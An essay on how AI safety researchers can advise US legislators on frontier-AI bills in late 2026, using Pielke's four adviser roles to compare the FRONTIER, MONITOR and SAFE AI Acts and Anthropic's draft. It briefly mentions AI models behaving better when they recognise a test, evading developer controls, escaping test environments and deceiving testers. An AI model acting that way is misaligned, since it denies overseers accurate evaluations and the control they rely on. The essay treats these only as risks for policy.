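Suppose a US legislator asks an AI safety researcher whether companies should need government approval before releasing a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence). Congress had several bills on this subject before it by December 2026. The researcher's answer would depend on which of Pielke's four roles they took.

A pure scientist would send the legislator a paper, perhaps one on how often models behave better when they recognise a test. The legislator would learn something about models but would have to work out alone what the findings meant for approval.

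A science arbiter would tell the legislator that research cannot settle whether companies should need approval, and would ask which facts would help the legislator decide. The legislator might then ask whether current tests can show that a model is safe to release. The arbiter would reply that tests can reveal some dangerous abilities but cannot prove that a model has none. The legislator could take this as a reason to require approval, because the tests find real dangers, or as a reason not to, because they miss too much.

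An issue advocate would call for government regulation of AI. *Check Before Launch*, from the centre-left think tank Third Way, argues that the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public and must do the same for its most powerful AI models. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) made similar demands in a letter to the Senate that at least 17 other organisations signed, including the research non-profit FAR.AI. The signatories asked for binding federal safety standards, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to pass stricter laws.

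An honest broker would first ask what the legislator wanted approval to achieve, then compare it with the other things Congress could do.

### The options in late 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Maloy is the only Republican formally behind any of the three.

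A fourth proposal came from Anthropic, which had been showing lawmakers a confidential draft until Politico published it in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft's main test would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Congress could also leave the administration's voluntary framework in place.

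| Option | What it would do | Main costs | What it would leave uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary framework (existing policy) | Developers let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before other partners get them | Delayed launches, under criteria the public cannot read | Developers who decline to take part, and dangers unrelated to hacking |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Registered evaluators test models and report imminent dangers within 72 hours; the government can ask a court to block a model | Evaluators' fees; states lose some of their own AI laws | Dangers that nobody can show to be imminent, and those outside the three listed causes |
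| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Private verifiers assess developers; the government can block dangerous models | Verifiers' fees, and public money to oversee the verifiers | No binding federal safety standard for models to meet |
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model; private verifiers do the testing | Safe models wait too, and officials gain power over every release | Risks from a model that its developer uses internally before seeking approval |
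| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies test models before internal or public use, against federal standards; developers are liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties | A large expert public staff; useful work may slow along with dangerous work | Most risks for the first 18 months, though emergency powers would start almost at once |

The drawbacks are inferred from how each proposal would work and are not estimated in dollars. There is a recent example of one of them, delay. According to the Center for American Progress, 12 days passed between OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 and the news that the administration had cleared a broad launch. How serious that delay is depends on what the testers could find in that time.

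The proposals differ most when test results are unclear, as they were in 2025 for the companies that could not rule out that their models would help novices build biological weapons. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would probably have to allow the release of such a model, because it could not show a court that the danger was imminent. Under the MONITOR Act, the company would need permission, and the regulator could refuse. A legislator who thinks a mistaken release would be much worse than a mistaken delay has reason to prefer the MONITOR Act, while one who fears that officials would use the power against companies they dislike has reason to prefer Anthropic's draft.

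Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. He is probably right, since the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's own models off the market in June without meeting any test like the one in the draft. But a legislator who thought the department had acted arbitrarily would see a stricter test as a benefit. An honest broker would explain both concerns, whereas Hashim argues from the first. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company promised to rewrite the part that would override state laws.

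A legislator would also need to decide who should run the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from nothing. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for licensed private verifiers because the necessary tests do not exist yet. Government testers would lack those tests too. Private firms might develop them sooner, but a firm that fails a developer's model may lose a customer. Anthropic's draft forbids payments that depend on the result, which removes the most direct incentive to pass a model, but firms would still want to be hired again.

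The government's AI testing centre has too little money to pay for the evaluators whom the SAFE AI Act would place inside companies. Third Way puts the centre's annual budget at $15 million, and the Associated Press puts it at $10 million.

The broker should also tell the legislator what the table omits. It leaves out Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligence because the legislator asked about approving releases, but the legislator may want to consider that bill too. The bill would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

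### A narrow question and a broad one

Pielke's procedure for choosing a role depends first on whether people agree about values and whether the scientific uncertainty is manageable. AI risk is too broad a subject for the procedure to give a single role.

AI safety researchers should act as science arbiters when a regulator deciding about a release needs the answer to a narrow question, such as whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon. People agree on the relevant value here, because almost nobody wants a stranger to be able to build one. Researchers can give a group of novices access to the model, give a similar group only the internet, and compare how far each gets with a harmless version of the task. The results will leave some doubt, because the volunteers may be less determined than a terrorist and the harmless task may be easier or harder than the real one. But researchers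 can estimate the doubt and reduce it with further tests.

Even here, the arbiter's job does not include making the decision, because people who agree that biological weapons are terrible may disagree about how much useful biology to give up in order to make them slightly harder to build.

Whether AI development should slow down is a broad question. Nix (2026), in *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*, found little agreement among lawmakers on what to do, even as pressure to act grew. The newsletter Transformer reported a poll in which voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown. But voters who support a slowdown may disagree about how long it should last and what they would give up for it. The facts are disputed as well. Researchers who have spent years on AI safety give very different probabilities of catastrophe, and nobody can repeat AI development to test those estimates.

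An example with invented numbers shows how facts and values combine. Suppose a five-year delay would cut the chance that AI kills everyone from 2% to 1%. With about 8 billion people alive, that saves 80 million lives on average. About 60 million people die each year, so about 300 million would die during the delay. If faster AI progress would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, the delay leads to 30 million deaths and looks worthwhile. If it would have prevented a third, the delay leads to 100 million deaths and looks like a mistake.

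That calculation counts only people alive today. Someone who also counts future generations would favour the delay in both cases, because extinction would prevent all of them from existing. Better forecasts could narrow the disagreement about medicine or the size of the risk, but a legislator would still have to decide how much weight to give to people who have not been born.

Under this procedure, then, researchers can address the broad question only as issue advocates or honest brokers. Those who say that the science requires a slowdown, or that it gives no reason for one, are engaged in stealth issue advocacy.

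In the legislator's question about approval, whether a test works is mostly a factual matter, but what result should block a release and who should have to prove what are policy choices. A researcher can answer the factual part as an arbiter and then set out options for the rest, as long as the legislator can tell where one ends and the other begins.

The SAFE AI Act draft would make this division harder to maintain. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let the government's testing centre require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to maintain specified levels of human oversight, so the centre could in effect forbid fully automated AI research. It may well be good for somebody to have this power, because testing models one at a time is little use if their abilities grow faster than anyone can test them. But a body that answers narrow questions would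 then be deciding the broad one. Congress could limit the problem by stating in the law what the bounds are for and how much risk it will accept.

### How much evidence before action

Legislators often ask researchers whether there is enough evidence to regulate yet. What counts as enough depends on how bad it would be to act too early or too late, so answering requires a value judgement that goes beyond an arbiter's role. The Dutch Outbreak Management Team made the same kind of judgement when it asked for solid evidence before supporting masks.

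Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argue in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025) that evidence should shape AI policy and that policy should help produce evidence. They want governments to encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release, and protect outside researchers who look for flaws.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments systematically neglect some risks if they set too high a standard of evidence before acting. The paper appeared several months before the *Science* article, in response to earlier calls for evidence-based policy. Harms that are new or hard to measure leave less evidence than familiar ones, and companies hold much of the evidence about their own models and choose what to publish. They also point out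 that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s called for more evidence in order to delay regulation.

The history shows that companies can misuse a demand for evidence, but people also ask for evidence because they want to avoid a bad law. The comparison with smoking is also limited, because researchers had studied the health of a great many smokers by the mid-1960s, while there are no past extinctions caused by AI to study. The argument about who holds the evidence is stronger than the argument from history. If a company has not looked for a danger, or has looked and not published, a legislator can learn very little from the lack of published evidence.

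The two papers' proposals are closer than their titles suggest. Casper and his co-authors propose 15 regulatory goals, most of which would help governments learn about AI risks through measures such as model registration, incident reporting, outside assessments and whistleblower protections. Several of the goals overlap with what Bommasani and colleagues want. Rules like these are worth having whether the risks turn out to be large or small, so a legislator can vote for them without first settling how large the risks are.

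Some of the bills contain such rules. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, as summarised in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), would require developers to report critical safety incidents and to publish an account of a frontier model's capabilities and risks when they deploy it. The largest developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation per day.

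Deciding how much evidence to require before a restriction such as licensing is harder, but an adviser can help by comparing the two possible mistakes. A needless licensing rule delays useful products and may protect large companies from small competitors, but Congress can repeal it. A release that leads to a catastrophe may be impossible to undo. That difference is a good reason to accept weaker evidence for restrictions on the most dangerous models than for ordinary regulation. But this is a value judgement, and a researcher who relies on it should say so.

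Advisers can also ask a legislator who opposes licensing what evidence would be enough to change their mind. If the answer is a controlled trial in which a model helps novices, researchers can run that trial, and the legislator will find it harder to ask for different evidence afterwards.

### The case for each role

The pure scientist's role is easy to underrate. If the Washington Examiner piece is right that the necessary tests do not exist, then every option in the table depends on someone inventing them. A researcher who spends a year on that may do more for safety than one who spends it in meetings. Pielke similarly thinks the inventors of substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons did more than the scientists who argued about regulation. But legislators seldom read technical papers, so a researcher who finds a serious danger and only publishes it is relying on someone else to notice.

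Science arbiters can help whichever party is in power. A legislator who opposes the SAFE AI Act and one who supports it both need to know whether a model can escape its test environment. The role's weakness is that arbiters depend on the questions they are asked, as SAGE did in early 2020. Arbiters can reduce this problem by telling officials about dangers they haven't been asked to measure.

Issue advocates are most useful when an option would otherwise have no supporter. Companies employ many people to argue against strict rules, and a researcher who believes that AI may kill millions of people has every right to argue for them. The experiments on public trust suggest that scientists usually lose little credibility by advocating openly. I think lack of expertise is a better objection to advocacy than loss of credibility. A researcher who can show that a model deceives its testers may not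 know whether licensing would work better than liability, or whether 18 months is long enough to set up a regulator. Researchers who advocate a particular bill therefore need help from people who understand law and government, and should be less confident about the bill than about the danger.

ARI's letter gets part of this right in asking for a few minimum safeguards without insisting on a particular bill. The revised FRONTIER Act would fall short of the letter's standard because it sets no binding federal safety standards. But ARI and the other signatories also wrote that the summer's incidents and whistleblower accounts "demand a strong response". The incidents are a good reason for one only when combined with a judgement about how much risk the public should bear.

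Honest brokers have become more useful now that Congress has detailed bills. A legislator with a small staff can hear from a dozen advocates and still not know that one bill covers models in internal use and another may not. Hashim and colleagues do some of the broker's work by comparing who would test models under each bill. They also call the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills and criticize the 18-month delay, so their article is partly open advocacy. Readers can still use the comparison if they disagree with those opinions.

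Acting as an honest broker has two drawbacks for AI safety. A balanced list of options can make a weak one look respectable, and a good list takes time to prepare, which an emergency may not allow. Birch argues that advisers may recommend a policy in an emergency. His argument would apply if a company were about to release a model that tests had shown to be catastrophically dangerous. It applies much less well to a bill whose main provisions would not take effect for 18 months.

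A single researcher will also struggle to produce a fair list, since most people who choose to work on AI safety already think the risks are serious. Pielke gives the job to committees for this reason. A committee on frontier AI should include someone who knows how to run a regulator, someone who has built large models, and at least one person who thinks licensing would be a mistake. If that person agrees that the final list describes their preferred policy fairly, the legislator has some reason to trust the rest.

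### Researchers who work for AI companies

Most of the modellers who advised SAGE worked at universities, but many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that Congress wants to regulate. Schiff (2026) writes in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that he has spent four years learning about AI from experts, companies and researchers. He could hardly have avoided the companies, because only their employees have seen the most advanced models before release.

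These employees may want to keep their jobs, and many will own shares in the company. They may also owe it confidentiality. A dispute at OpenAI shows how that can affect safety work. On 9 October 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust".

*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says the company objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, although talking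 to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. OpenAI has good reasons to protect some information, including details that would help someone steal a model, and a safety researcher can break a reasonable rule. But the case is a problem for legislators even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Researchers at the company now know they could lose their jobs for a mistake about what they may tell an outside evaluator. Some will say less, and a legislator who receives a cautious answer will not know whether the researcher is unsure of the facts or afraid of breaking a rule.

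Company researchers can still act as arbiters on facts they know firsthand, provided they declare their employer and say when confidentiality prevents a full answer. They can also advocate, as the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz did when he supported, in a personal capacity, a ban on superintelligence. They are poorly placed to be honest brokers, because several of the options would cost their employer money. A legislator should ask someone else to draw up the list of options, then ask company researchers to correct any factual errors.

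Anthropic's draft bill is a less clear case. The company advocated openly to the lawmakers who received the draft, since they knew who had written it. A spokesperson confirmed that the draft was genuine and, according to Bot Mutiny, said it represented proposals the company had been promoting since June. But the public could not read the legal text until Politico published it, and the text is where Anthropic proposed limits on the government's power to block models like its own. The company agreed to change part of the text after critics read it, and they could have objected earlier if Anthropic had published the draft when it began showing it to Congress.

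The law could make company researchers more reliable advisers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the July version of the FRONTIER Act for containing no whistleblower protections. Such protections would let employees report a danger to the government without having to guess whether their employer would call it a breach of trust. The SAFE AI Act's plan to put government evaluators inside companies would also help, because the evaluators would see the same models as the companies' researchers but would not depend on the companies for their jobs. Their independence would depend on how well the government protected them from political pressure, which it has not done reliably at its own testing centre.

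### When the government has not asked

SAGE advised ministers who had to respond to Covid-19, but governments can ignore AI risk for much longer. At the Paris AI summit in early 2025, US Vice-President JD Vance said he was not there "to talk about AI safety." A science arbiter answers policymakers' factual questions, and so has little to do when they aren't interested in the subject.

Whittlestone is an adviser at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, she suggests three things researchers can do.

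The first is to raise interest by making better arguments to politicians or the public, as ControlAI has done. This is issue advocacy if the researcher asks for a policy, but not if they only send an unrequested forecast of what a model might be able to do in a year.

The second is to propose policies that reduce AI risk and also serve a goal the government already has. A minister who cares about economic growth might support using AI to develop vaccines, which could also protect people against a pathogen designed with AI. One who cares about security might pay for better testing or for plans for a major cyberattack response. Whittlestone insists that the benefit to the other goal must be genuine. She is right, because a researcher who privately cares only about extinction but talks only about growth comes close to stealth issue advocacy. The researcher can avoid this by giving both reasons,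 even if the minister is interested in only one.

Preparing for cyberattacks is useful to almost any government, but limits on how fast AI improves conflict with the goal of faster growth. Researchers who offer only the policies ministers already find attractive would repeat the mistake SAGE's modellers made with lockdowns.

Whittlestone's third suggestion is to prepare for when interest returns, for instance by writing blueprints for regulation that no government would pass today. She thought an incident or a startling new capability might revive that interest. In its September 2026 letter, ARI cited that summer's wave of incidents involving groups of AI agents as a reason for the Senate to act, and by early December legislators had three detailed bills.

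Politicians can move quickly once they become interested in an issue. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act went from part of a discussion draft to an introduced bill in seven weeks. A researcher who began comparing licensing, liability and private verification only after the draft appeared would have had less than two months to influence the text. A good comparison takes longer than that, especially if the committee writing it includes people who disagree.

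This makes Whittlestone's third path the best use of a period when nobody is asking for advice, and it is mostly work for honest brokers. They can compare unpopular options as well as popular ones, because no minister is waiting for a recommendation. They should include a plan for ending each restriction. But a comparison does no good if legislators never hear of it, so some researchers also have to campaign. Whittlestone doubts that any one person or organisation could follow all three paths. It would be sensible for different groups to take them, so that a legislator who dislikes the campaigners can still trust the people who wrote the comparison.
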